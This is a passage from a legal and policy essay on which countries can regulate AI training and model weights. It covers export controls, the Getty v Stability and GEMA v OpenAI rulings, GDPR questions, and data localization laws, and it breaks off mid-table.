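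A defender of the rule can reply that the EU orders nobody in Japan to do anything, and that a company selling only to Japanese customers can ignore the rule. Countries also refuse imports because of how they were made abroad. For example, in patent law, which Rättzén uses as a comparison, international treaties let the owner of a patented process block imports of products made with it abroad. But states negotiated those treaties together, whereas the EU adopted recital 106 alone. Rättzén therefore calls for a similar international effort in copyright, and also considers whether regulators should focus on outputs rather than training data.

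The reply is reasonable on jurisdiction, because sales in a market are a genuine connection to it, but it describes what happens in practice less well. A developer cannot remove a newspaper's articles from the weights for European customers only. Unless the developer trains two models, a German newspaper's opt-out also shapes the model that people use in Osaka.

The rule may not do what the recital suggests. Recitals help courts interpret EU legislation but do not create obligations by themselves. The article requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which does not ordinarily cover copying in Japan. A developer could argue that it only has to respect opt-outs for the copies it makes inside the EU. The recital is good evidence that legislators wanted more, and a court would have to decide how much weight to give it. Even on the broad reading, the article creates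 a regulatory duty and would not let the newspaper sue for infringement over the copying in Osaka.

### Where companies train, and why

Copyright law does not appear to decide where companies train, as there is no sign of a rush to countries with the most permissive copyright exceptions, such as Japan and Singapore. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in 2025 that about three quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had identified was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. The data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world total, so the exact shares are uncertain. American developers rely on fair use, a defence that courts apply case by case, and copyright owners have sued most of the large developers.

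Power, chips and capital explain where models are trained better than differences in law do. The largest clusters use as much electricity as a city, and their owners need investors who will pay tens of billions of dollars for buildings and hardware. Singapore has a copyright exception favourable to AI developers but very little spare land or power. Its government stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 under tight conditions. When OpenAI announced a large data centre in northern Norway in 2025, it cited cheap hydropower and a cool climate among its reasons. Norway applies most of the EU's single-market law, so a company looking mainly for light regulation would have been unlikely to choose it.

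This is limited evidence against Rättzén, because American developers may have stayed in the United States because its law was already lenient enough. If the US Supreme Court held that training on copyrighted books is never fair use, the Japanese exception would immediately become more valuable, and companies with data centres in several countries could move their next training run without building anything. The evidence so far supports only the narrower conclusion that moderate differences in copyright law have not outweighed differences in power and capital.

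Export controls have had a much stronger effect. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, but for years Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained a model there on about 300 rented servers. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centres in Southeast Asia. The same month, the Journal traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's then-newest chips to a data centre in Jakarta, whose operator had bought them to serve INF Tech, a Shanghai company. Chinese companies almost certainly do some of their training abroad, but it is hard to say how much because these reports draw largely on unnamed insiders.

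These companies chose where to train because of a law, but they were seeking chips rather than laxer safety or copyright rules. At home, they would have had to train on worse chips or too few of them. Avoiding that is a far stronger incentive than avoiding an opt-out notice on a newspaper's website. The cases therefore show that companies can move training, but not that ordinary regulation would make them do so.

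### A test based on headquarters

The United States has tried to close this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the agency that runs American export controls, took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. This applies when the companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by having a Singaporean subsidiary rent the chips in Malaysia.

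Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, for several years the standard training chip, scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

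At 40 per cent of their top speed, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, so they would take nearly 13 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The chips in Jakarta are newer and each scores more than twice as high, so that cluster is at about seven times the threshold.

The threshold limits computing power at any one time, not the size of a training run, so the Delaware company's trick of passing a half-finished model from site to site would not help. A Chinese customer that used one small data centre after another would still train slowly. Using several at once to train one model would require them to exchange results constantly, and the threshold also applies to "linked data centers" that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole.

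The rule also covers later changes of use. If a Malaysian data centre buys chips to serve a local bank and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the data centre then needs a licence. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one, or they face restrictions on future exports. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the Bureau's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements can be contested. The rule may still change, since the Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January.

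The Bureau exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. This could be a large gap, because some of the Chinese companies with the greatest need for computing power run shopping and video apps. The exemption also makes the need for a licence depend on what the chips are doing. Nobody can see that from outside the building, and the same servers could switch between ranking videos and training a language model.

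The United States claims authority over the chips used for training in Malaysia because they rely on American technology, so it does not need to treat the training as conduct on American soil. It puts the duty on suppliers and data centres, most of which want to keep buying such chips, and this gives the rule force where American officers have no power to act. The Bureau also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. Malaysia might well object that a foreign government is deciding whom a Malaysian data centre may serve. Rättzén makes much the same complaint about the EU.

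Moving a headquarters is harder than moving a training run, but companies do it. Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, relocated from China to Singapore in 2025. The Bureau has partly anticipated such moves by considering a company's ultimate parent and by telling suppliers to investigate direct and indirect ownership.

Place has not disappeared from the American rules. The same document requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that somebody will divert them. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files certain reports. The Delaware company could therefore equip its Singapore data centre without a licence, while the Brazilian firm could not receive the same chips in São Paulo unless its supplier had one. (The document also formally rescinds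 an earlier framework that included a control on weights.)

### Racing to the bottom, or following the largest market

People who worry about regulatory arbitrage often predict a race to the bottom, in which countries weaken their rules to attract or keep developers. Others expect the standards of large markets to spread abroad. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's version of this the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules worldwide when the EU market is too valuable to give up and separate versions of a product would cost too much.

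Governments and courts have given both sides some support. The Delhi court feared that an injunction against training would harm AI development in India, and counted this in OpenAI's favour. A race to the bottom would produce this kind of reasoning. But AZB & Partners also describe a December 2025 proposal by India's industry department to make AI developers pay royalties for training through a mandatory blanket licence. In Canada, a parliamentary committee recommended in April 2026 that developers be required to get owners' consent before training on their works, a proposal that Geist opposes. Countries would be unlikely to consider either proposal if they expected any regulation to drive developers away.

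The outcome probably depends on whether a rule applies to training or to sales. If Norway alone required expensive safety tests for every training run there, a developer could train in Sweden and still sell to Norwegians. Norway would be under pressure to relax the rule, though its cheap hydropower would give it some room to resist. A rule on sales in the EU creates no such pressure, because the developer would face it wherever it trained. Training also fits Bradford's condition about separate versions fairly well, since a second run for a second market roughly doubles the cost. Rättzén notes that other countries followed the EU's example in data privacy and could do so again, which would leave fewer markets where a developer could ignore the opt-outs.

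A developer that dislikes a market's rules can also withhold its model from that market. This is separate from moving the training, although people often call both "leaving". In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. It wrote the restriction into the Llama 3.2 licence without moving any training. The licence withheld the rights to the multimodal models from individuals living in the EU and companies with their main place of business there.

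When a developer moves its training to avoid a country's strict rules, that country loses its power to inspect the run, but its residents still get the model. If the developer instead withholds a release, residents lose the model, or at least lawful access to it, and the country has less to regulate. Its government may also face pressure to relax the rules, so even a market as large as the EU can export its standards only while compliance costs less than the market is worth. Withholding works poorly with open weights. Once Meta had published the Llama 3.2 files for the rest of the world, a developer in Berlin could find a copy and use it by ignoring the licence.

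## The place where weights are stored or downloaded

Once the developer in Berlin has downloaded Llama 3.2, a complete copy of the model is in Germany. German police can seize the disk and a German court can give its owner orders, wherever Meta trained the model. Whether Germany has a legal reason to use those powers depends on how its law classifies the file. Copyright owners have argued that weights are an imported article, or that they contain protected works. The United States classified some weights as controlled technology for a time.

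### An imported article

Copyright statutes have long dealt with goods made abroad. If a foreign factory prints pirated books and a trader ships them to London, British law does not cover the printing, but it can cover the import. Under section 27(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported article is an "infringing copy" if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. If weights fit that definition, British law can apply to a model trained abroad whenever a copy is imported, which would close part of Rättzén's loophole.

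Getty Images, a photo agency, tried this against Stability AI, the English company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Work on the model took place in several countries. Academics at German universities designed its architecture, a non-profit in Hamburg compiled the list of 5.85 billion image links and captions that the training drew on, and Stability provided rented Amazon computers outside the UK.

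Getty originally complained about the training, the outputs and the import. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) records that Getty dropped the training claim shortly before closing submissions, acknowledging that it had no evidence of training in the UK. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith therefore made no finding about where the training happened. Getty also gave up its claim about outputs, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. A later ruling on the terms of the order, the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), formally dismissed the abandoned claims. The judge wanted the order to state that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody in the UK or elsewhere could present the dismissal as a decision on their merits. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes the judge as writing that Getty may be able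 to bring a training case where the training took place, and Getty has also sued Stability in California.

On the remaining claim, about import, Stability argued that an "article" has to be a physical object. The judge disagreed, because the Act defines copying to include electronic storage "in any medium" and courts generally read statutes in the light of later technology. If only physical objects counted, authors would lose protection whenever somebody dealt in electronic copies electronically. The judgment wrongly describes cloud storage as having "no physical instantiation", when Amazon's cloud consists of drives in buildings. The conclusion doesn't depend on this mistake, because a download also ends up on a drive.

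Getty lost because the judge found that the weights were not an "infringing copy". Getty had argued that what counted was how an article was made, and that making these weights had involved copying millions of photographs. The judge held that an article must contain a copy at some point to be an infringing copy. In an earlier case, *Sony v Ball* (2004), a memory chip had held copied data for a fraction of a second, and the court treated it as an infringing copy for that moment only. On the facts both sides accepted, Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a copy of any photograph. Getty's barrister warned that developers could infringe abroad and import the results. The judge replied that Parliament cannot have intended the section to cover something that isn't a copy.

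In case a higher court disagrees, the judge also decided what would count as an import. People in the UK had downloaded Stable Diffusion many times, perhaps millions of times, and each download brought a copy into the country. Stability also ran a hosted version, DreamStudio, on servers abroad. Its UK users never received the weights, so Getty accepted that those users imported nothing.

This distinction favours developers who do not release their weights. If the Delaware company in the running example serves London customers from Ireland, the import rule cannot apply to it, whatever "infringing copy" means. If the company publishes the weights and a London firm downloads them, the rule might apply to both. It would not apply to a hobbyist who downloads them, because the Act exempts imports for private and domestic use.

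The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on all its grounds, calling the issue one "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, a November 2026 analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, previewed the Court of Appeal hearing that month. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. If Getty wins, many models would probably become infringing copies when they are brought into the UK, even if they were trained lawfully in a country such as Singapore, because British law has no general exception for commercial training on copyrighted works. Developers of hosted models could avoid this by keeping their servers outside the UK, which would add very little delay for British users. Dublin is less than 500 kilometres from London, and a signal in optical fibre makes the round trip in about five milliseconds.

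### A container of songs and personal data

A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court reached what looks like the opposite result in *GEMA v OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, had sued over nine well-known German song lyrics that ChatGPT could repeat in response to simple prompts. The court found the lyrics too long and complex for the matching outputs to be a coincidence. It concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that the weights therefore contained copies. The lyrics existed in the model only as numbers affecting the probability of the next word, but the court held that a copy can take any form as long as people can perceive the work with technical help. It also held that the German exception for text and data mining did not apply, because the exception covers copies that a developer needs for analysing data, not lasting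 copies in the model. The judgment was not final, since OpenAI could appeal.

The two courts disagree less than the headlines suggested, because they considered different facts. The experts in London agreed that image models can memorise pictures, but Getty didn't allege that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of its photographs, and it expressly accepted that the weights contained no copies. GEMA argued that the model it sued over had memorised works and that the weights did contain copies, and it used the model's outputs to prove this.

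An expert witness in London pointed out that the weights were far too small to hold the training images. The dataset takes up about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes:

3.44 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ 5.85 × 10⁹ images ≈ 0.6 bytes per image

A model with less than one byte per training photograph can't have stored them all, but that average is no evidence about any particular image. Nine lyrics of 2,000 characters each come to 18 kilobytes, about a fifty-millionth of a one-terabyte model, and a developer could easily miss so little memorised text. A British court could therefore accept everything in the *Getty* judgment and still find that a model with memorised lyrics contains infringing copies. The courts still differ somewhat on the law. The London judge described weights as purely the product of learned patterns, while the Munich court treated a pattern from which a user could recover the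 text as a copy of it.

Under the Munich court's reasoning, whenever the Delaware company copies the weights to another data centre, it also copies any lyrics they contain. Because copyright applies separately in each country, the company needs a licence or an exception in every country where it stores the weights, even as an idle backup. If a court instead finds that the weights contain no copies of the lyrics, the company doesn't need these licences or exceptions, and copyright owners can only challenge the training or the outputs.

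Data protection law raises a similar question about personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that large language models do not store personal data at all. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a more cautious view in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December at the request of the Irish regulator. The Board concluded that regulators have to judge each model separately. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely, considering all the means that somebody might reasonably use:

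- somebody extracts personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model;
- a user obtains such data through queries, whether or not the user intended to.

If a model fails this test, storing it is a form of processing personal data. But the server's location matters much less under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, than under copyright law. The GDPR covers processing in the context of a company's establishment in the EU, wherever the computers are. It also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. If the Delaware company rented disk space from an Irish cloud firm, the GDPR would impose some duties on the cloud firm, but the rental alone would not bring the Delaware company's own processing under it. If the company ran its European business from an office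 in Dublin, the GDPR would still apply to that business even if the disks were moved to Singapore.

### A controlled technology

Export controls do not depend on any theory of what a weights file contains. Under these controls, the country that a technology comes from claims authority over copies in other countries, whereas under copyright law a country regulates the copies on its own soil.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also added the weights of certain advanced models to the American list of controlled items, under classification 4E091. A briefing on JD Supra describes the result as a worldwide licensing requirement for closed-weight models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing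 Its Framework* (2025) adds that a related "foreign direct product" rule covered some weights that companies had trained in other countries. The United States uses this type of rule to claim authority over things made abroad with American technology.

The model in the running example, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would have been well below the threshold. A model with ten times the computation would have been covered. Copying that model from Virginia to Ireland would have been an export, and copying it from Ireland to Singapore would have been a re-export, which also needs American permission. The rule had exceptions for companies based in the United States and eighteen partner countries, so the company could probably have kept both foreign copies if it met certain security conditions. It would have needed a licence to give a copy to the firm in São Paulo.

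The control applied when weights crossed a border, which the Bureau knew could happen straight after training. The rule, reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, therefore gave cloud firms a new "red flag". They were to be suspicious when helping to train a 4E091 model for a customer if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in certain countries. Such a customer would presumably want to take the finished weights home.

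The control did not cover published weights. American export rules generally don't apply to technology that its owner has made available to the public without restrictions, and requiring a licence to send someone a file makes little sense when they can already download it. The Bureau also judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks at the time. It exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one as well, so a developer anywhere in the world could narrow the control by publishing a more powerful model.

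A company needed a licence to send a copy of its weights to a single customer in Brazil but not to publish them for everyone, even though publication is irreversible. Few companies would give away a model that had cost them hundreds of millions of dollars just to avoid applying for a licence. The exemption was a bigger gap for companies that had planned to publish anyway.

Nobody ever enforced the rule, as the Bureau of Industry and Security confirms in the chip rule of 19 November 2026, which rescinded it. GAO, the auditor that serves the US Congress, gives 13 January 2025 as the date the rule took effect and 15 May as the main deadline for compliance. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the head of the Bureau under President Trump, told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. It then remained in the regulations for another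 eighteen months. Morrison Foerster lists 4E091 among the deleted provisions, though some parts of the framework on chips survive.

No general American export control therefore currently applies to weights. The government can still restrict particular models. In June 2026 it imposed controls by letter on two of Anthropic's models, then later decided to lift them, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

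### Could the United States license publication?

A future rule could try to close the gap by requiring a licence before anyone publishes a powerful model's weights. The Bureau has already set a similar limit on its exemption for published software. Since 2020, it has controlled files that let a 3D printer or machine tool produce a firearm, even when somebody posts them online.

Such a rule would face a challenge under the US Constitution's First Amendment protection of free speech. American courts are especially hostile to "prior restraints", which require a speaker to get official permission before publishing. The main precedents arose from export controls on encryption software in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to post the source code of an encryption program on the internet. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the export licensing system was an unconstitutional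 prior restraint. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming.

That reasoning is hard to extend to weights. A programmer can learn an author's method by reading source code, but people don't read a trillion numbers to learn what a developer thinks. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is therefore no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. But researchers need the actual numbers to study how models work, and a scientist who publishes weights so that others can check a result is taking part in a scientific discussion.

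Even if courts gave weights some protection as speech, the government might still win. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. A licensing rule for models that help people build weapons would have a similar justification. But *Corley* concerned an order against particular defendants after a trial. A rule that made every developer wait for an official's approval would be harder to defend, particularly if it had vague criteria and no deadline.

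The First Amendment argument is much weaker for unpublished weights, because a company that moves a file from its own computer in Virginia to its own computer in Singapore is not communicating with anyone. American courts will therefore probably accept controls on private transfers more readily than controls on public releases, even though a public release creates more copies that cannot be retrieved.

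### What a court can do with one copy

Suppose an Irish songwriter proves that the Delaware company's hosted model has memorised some lyrics, and an Irish court accepts the Munich reasoning. The copy of the model on the company's Irish servers would then be unlawful. The court could send officers to seize the disks, order the company to delete the copy, or forbid the company to move it while the case continues.

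A cloud firm may spread one customer's file over many drives that also hold other customers' files, so seizing the drives could also cut off a hospital's access to its records. It's usually easier to order the firm to block access to the file. The court may also want to preserve a copy, because the weights are the best evidence that the model memorised the lyrics.

None of this stops the model, because the company can switch its European customers to another copy. If the court only orders the deletion of the existing file, the company can also put a new one in Ireland within minutes. The songwriter needs an order that binds the company and covers future copies. Its effect depends on its terms and on whether the company has published the weights:

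| Order from the Irish court | Effect on a hosted model | Effect on published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the Irish copy | The company serves customers from Singapore and can restore the file | The company and everybody else in Ireland can download it again |
| Do not send the weights out of Ireland | Almost none, because there are copies abroad | None |
| Keep no copy in Ireland, now or later | The company has to serve Irish customers from abroad | Binds the company, but no one else in Ireland |
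| Delete every copy in the world | Ends the model if the company obeys | Leaves strangers' copies intact |

The Irish court would struggle to justify the last order. It is acting because there is an unlawful copy in Ireland, and Irish copyright law does not cover a copy in Virginia. The songwriter normally has copyright in the United States and Singapore too, but would have to prove infringement under each country's law, and in the United States the company might have a fair use defence. A safety statute could provide a broader ground than copyright, but the justification would then have to be the danger that the model poses to people in Ireland, and the presence of one copy there would add little to that justification.

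Courts sometimes give orders with worldwide effect. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that Google remove another company's websites from its search results everywhere, because removing them only from Google's Canadian site would not prevent the harm. A federal court in California then barred Equustek, which had won the order, from enforcing it in the United States. Google had a reason to comply because it has a large business in Canada. The Delaware company might have only rented servers in Ireland, which it could abandon.

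American authorities are much better placed to make this company delete everything. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to destroy models as well as data. In a 2021 settlement, the photo app company Everalbum had to delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The order applied to the company, so it didn't matter where the files were. In the EU, the Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 also mentions that a regulator may order a model's deletion after unlawful training, if deletion is proportionate. Proportionality is a serious obstacle in copyright cases as well. A court might hesitate to order the destruction of a model worth hundreds of millions of euros over one songwriter's lyrics when the company could retrain it or filter its outputs.

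Stability gave the London court a voluntary undertaking and had retired all the versions of Stable Diffusion at issue by December 2025, but this did not affect copies of the published weights that people had already downloaded. If the Court of Appeal finds for Getty, the Act would let a copyright owner ask for the delivery of infringing copies in a business's "possession, custody or control". Getty would have to find and pursue each business separately, and it could not use this power against people who keep the model at home for personal use. It could also ask a court to make Hugging Face, the website where Stability published the weights, block British downloads. This would make the model harder to find, but somebody with a copy could put it on another site.

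An order forbidding transfer is most useful when only one copy exists or when a company has caught a thief early. Its weakness is that one breach, lasting minutes, defeats it permanently. A court could make a breach slower by ordering the data centre to limit how fast data can leave. Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in 2025 to protect its own weights from theft. If the court capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, a one-terabyte model would need more than nine days to leave the building:

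8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁷ bits per second = 800,000 seconds ≈ 9.3 days

A low cap on the data leaving a data centre would slow the copying of weights enough for officials to notice and react. The cap would be impractical for a cloud firm with many customers, but a data centre that only answers text queries for one model sends out fairly little data. It would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

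## Data localization laws as precedents for weights

Many countries have data localization laws, which require companies to keep certain data inside the country. These laws mostly cover personal data, and the ones below do not mention weights, but a government that wanted to keep a model within its reach would probably start from their wording. The laws differ a lot in what they require.

### Four different duties

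A localization law may require a company to keep a copy of the data in the country, keep the only copy there, meet conditions before sending data abroad, or do all the processing domestically.

Russia has the best-known law requiring companies to keep a copy of data in the country. *The Personal Data Architecture of Russia* (Churshina and Kruglikova, 2025) explains that since September 2015, Law 242-FZ has required companies that collect Russian citizens' personal data to store and process it in a "primary" database in Russia. They could then send it abroad for further processing. Russia blocked LinkedIn after it refused to comply.

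Russia tightened the wording of its data localization law on 1 July 2025. According to *New rules regarding the localization of personal data of Russian citizens* (B1, 2025), a briefing by a Russian consultancy, the old version required companies to use databases in Russia when they collected personal data. The new version forbids them to record, store, update or retrieve the data in databases outside Russia at that stage. It doesn't clearly say whether companies may still make copies abroad afterwards. Smakova (2025), in *a Law Tightening the Requirements for The Localization of Personal Data*, argues that they may, because "transfer" is not on the list of forbidden operations, but also reports that members of the Russian parliament had described the change as a complete ban on transfers. If those members are right, companies must now keep the only copy in Russia. A repeat offender can be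 fined up to 18 million roubles.

The Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018) requires payment companies to store all their payment data "in a system only in India", so that the bank has "unfettered supervisory access". If part of a transaction takes place abroad, the company may also store the data on that part abroad. The bank's later FAQ, also titled *Storage of Payment System Data*, allows companies to process payments abroad if they bring the data back to India and delete it from foreign systems within 24 hours or one business day, whichever is earlier. In 2021 the bank barred American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers because the companies had not complied. It lifted the last of these bans in August 2022.

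China sets conditions for sending data abroad. According to Arnold & Porter's *China Data Privacy and Cybersecurity* (2026), a company must pass a government security assessment if it operates critical infrastructure or sends abroad the personal data of more than a million people or sensitive data on more than 10,000. For smaller transfers, it can file a standard contract with the regulator or, since January 2026, obtain a certificate. Article 5 of the rules, translated by the Japanese bank SMBC, exempts most companies that send ordinary data on fewer than 100,000 people in a year. Access from abroad to data stored in China also counts as an export, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *《数据出境安全评估办法》答记者问*, a set of answers to journalists from 2022.

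The EU's GDPR also sets conditions for sending data abroad rather than requiring companies to store it in Europe. The European Commission can decide that another country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, which lets data flow there freely. Otherwise companies can use standard contract clauses, among other routes, as Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the Commission's decisions for the United States in 2015 and 2020 because of American surveillance, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

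The second judgment, *Schrems II*, left the standard clauses in force but required exporters to check whether the destination's law would let the recipient comply with them. If it would not, and extra safeguards such as encryption could not fix this, the exporter had to stop the transfer. Where nobody can meet this requirement, it has the same effect as a ban. A third framework for transfers to the United States survived its first court challenge in September 2025, and the French politician who brought the challenge appealed the next month. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, calls that framework politically fragile.

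Australia requires local processing for its national system of electronic health records. Section 77 of the My Health Records Act, in the July 2026 version from the Federal Register of Legislation (2026), applies to the system's operator and to the companies that run its databases and portals or provide services under contract. They may not hold the records or process the information outside Australia, or let anyone else do so. Only the operator has an exception, which covers information that does not identify anyone. Offenders face up to five years in prison.

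This duty can bring weights into a country even if the law doesn't mention them. If an Australian contractor wants a model to summarise patients' records, it can't send the records to the Delaware company's copy in Singapore, so somebody has to run a copy of the model in Australia.

### Microsoft's e-mails in Dublin

In December 2013, a judge in New York issued a warrant in a drug-trafficking investigation for a Microsoft customer's e-mails. Microsoft handed over the account details it kept in the United States but refused to hand over the e-mails, which were on a server in Dublin. Its staff in the United States could have copied them remotely.

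The government argued that the warrant worked like a subpoena, so Microsoft had to produce any data it controlled, wherever the data was stored. Two judges agreed, but a federal appeals court reversed them in July 2016. The 1986 statute did not mention foreign countries, so the court presumed it applied only within the United States, and held that the invasion of the customer's privacy would take place in Ireland. The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018. Before it ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act and the government obtained a new warrant, so the Court dismissed the case as moot.

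Under the CLOUD Act, a provider must disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The Act lets a provider ask a court to cancel an order that risks breaking foreign law, but only if the customer is neither an American nor a US resident and the foreign country has a special agreement with the United States, which Ireland did not have in 2018. Storage in Dublin had protected the e-mails for four years only because an old statute was unclear, and Congress could remove that protection without asking Ireland.

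European governments still worry that American authorities could obtain their citizens' data from American companies. In June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director, under oath before a French Senate committee, could not guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's agreement.

The CLOUD Act covers only communications and customer records held by communications and cloud companies, and it only helps investigators obtain a copy. If a German developer stored its weights with Amazon in Frankfurt, an American court could arguably order Amazon to hand them over, though Amazon could supply only an encrypted file if the developer alone held the key. The Act would not let the court order Amazon to delete the weights or stop serving German customers.

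A government that can give orders to a provider may be able to cut off the provider's customers as well as read their data, even if all the servers are in Europe. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to a Microsoft e-mail account after the United States imposed sanctions. Microsoft denied that it had suspended services to the court.

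### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre located in one country but under the jurisdiction and control of another. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the first to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg. Estonia runs most of its government online and had suffered a large cyberattack in 2007. It wanted to keep copies of its essential records, such as the land and population registers, where an attack on Estonia could not destroy them.

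Under the agreement, Luxembourg's officials may not enter the server rooms without Estonia's permission, and its courts may not seize the equipment. The rooms are still in Luxembourg's territory. The two countries wrote a separate treaty because the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which protects embassies, did not clearly cover a rented server room. Localization laws preserve control by keeping data at home, whereas Estonia sent copies abroad and negotiated to keep control of them. If Luxembourg cut off the power, the servers would stop working, even though Estonia would have a good legal complaint.

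Saudi Arabia wants to offer similar terms much more widely. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes a draft of April 2025 under which data centres in the kingdom could host a foreign entity's data, applications and services under foreign law. There would be three types:

- Private hubs, which DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describes as operated solely by a "guest country", are the closest to Estonia's arrangement.
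- Extended hubs would let a company operate a data centre under an arrangement with a guest country.
- Virtual hubs would let a service provider host customers' content under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi government has approved.

The law may also be a way to get chips. Computer Weekly reported that analysts and industry insiders expected embassy status to help Saudi Arabia obtain AI chips that American export controls had kept from it. A government might be more comfortable allowing an export if its own law applied in the building where the chips ended up.

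Consultation on the draft closed in May 2025, but it was still under review in June 2026, according to Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026). If Saudi Arabia adopts it, the Delaware company might be able to keep a copy of its weights in Riyadh under American law. This arrangement would depend on Saudi Arabia's consent, so a developer couldn't create it alone. The draft would not settle whether a third country such as Germany could regulate what the model does for German customers.

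### What localization costs and what it achieves

Most studies of localization estimate its costs, and they rely heavily on economic models. *The Costs of Data Localisation* (Bauer et al., 2014), written for the Brussels think tank ECIPE, estimated how much data rules would reduce productivity in each industry and put the results into a standard model of world trade. It predicted GDP losses of 0.1 per cent in India, 0.4 per cent in the EU, 1.1 per cent in China and 1.7 per cent in Vietnam. These figures come from simulations, and several of the laws simulated had not yet passed. They also include the cost of related privacy and security rules, so localization alone would presumably cost less.

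Cory and Dascoli (2021), in *How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally*, used an index of how tightly countries restrict data. Over five years, they associated a one-point increase in the index with a 7 per cent fall in gross trade output, 2.9 per cent lower productivity and 1.5 per cent higher prices in industries that depend on data. Their publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, campaigns against such barriers and takes money from technology companies. Countries that restrict data may also differ in other ways that hold back trade, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the restrictions.

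Leviathan Security Group, a consultancy, compared cloud prices in 2015 and found that some companies forced to buy computing locally would pay 30 to 60 per cent more. The gap has probably narrowed where the large cloud firms have since built data centres, but computing for AI depends on scarce chips, so the 2015 figures are a poor guide to the cost of running a model locally.

There is less evidence on whether localization works. In *The Effects of Data Localization on Cybersecurity*, Swire and Kennedy-Mayo reviewed an international security standard and concluded that localization would make 13 of its 14 groups of controls harder to apply, partly because security teams need to compare data from several countries to spot an attack. They did not count actual breaches. India's central bank got Mastercard to comply, but Russia lost access to LinkedIn. In both cases the government's leverage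 came from its market, since a company that didn't want Indian or Russian customers could have ignored the law.

### One model for every country

India can demand the only copy of its payment data while other countries demand the only copy of theirs, because each set of records is mostly about different people and transactions. A model can't be divided like this. The Delaware company's weights serve customers in Brazil and Germany alike, and no part of the file belongs to either country. Suppose Brazil imposed each of the four duties on the weights:

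| Duty | What the company would have to do | Could Germany impose the same duty? |
|---|---|---|
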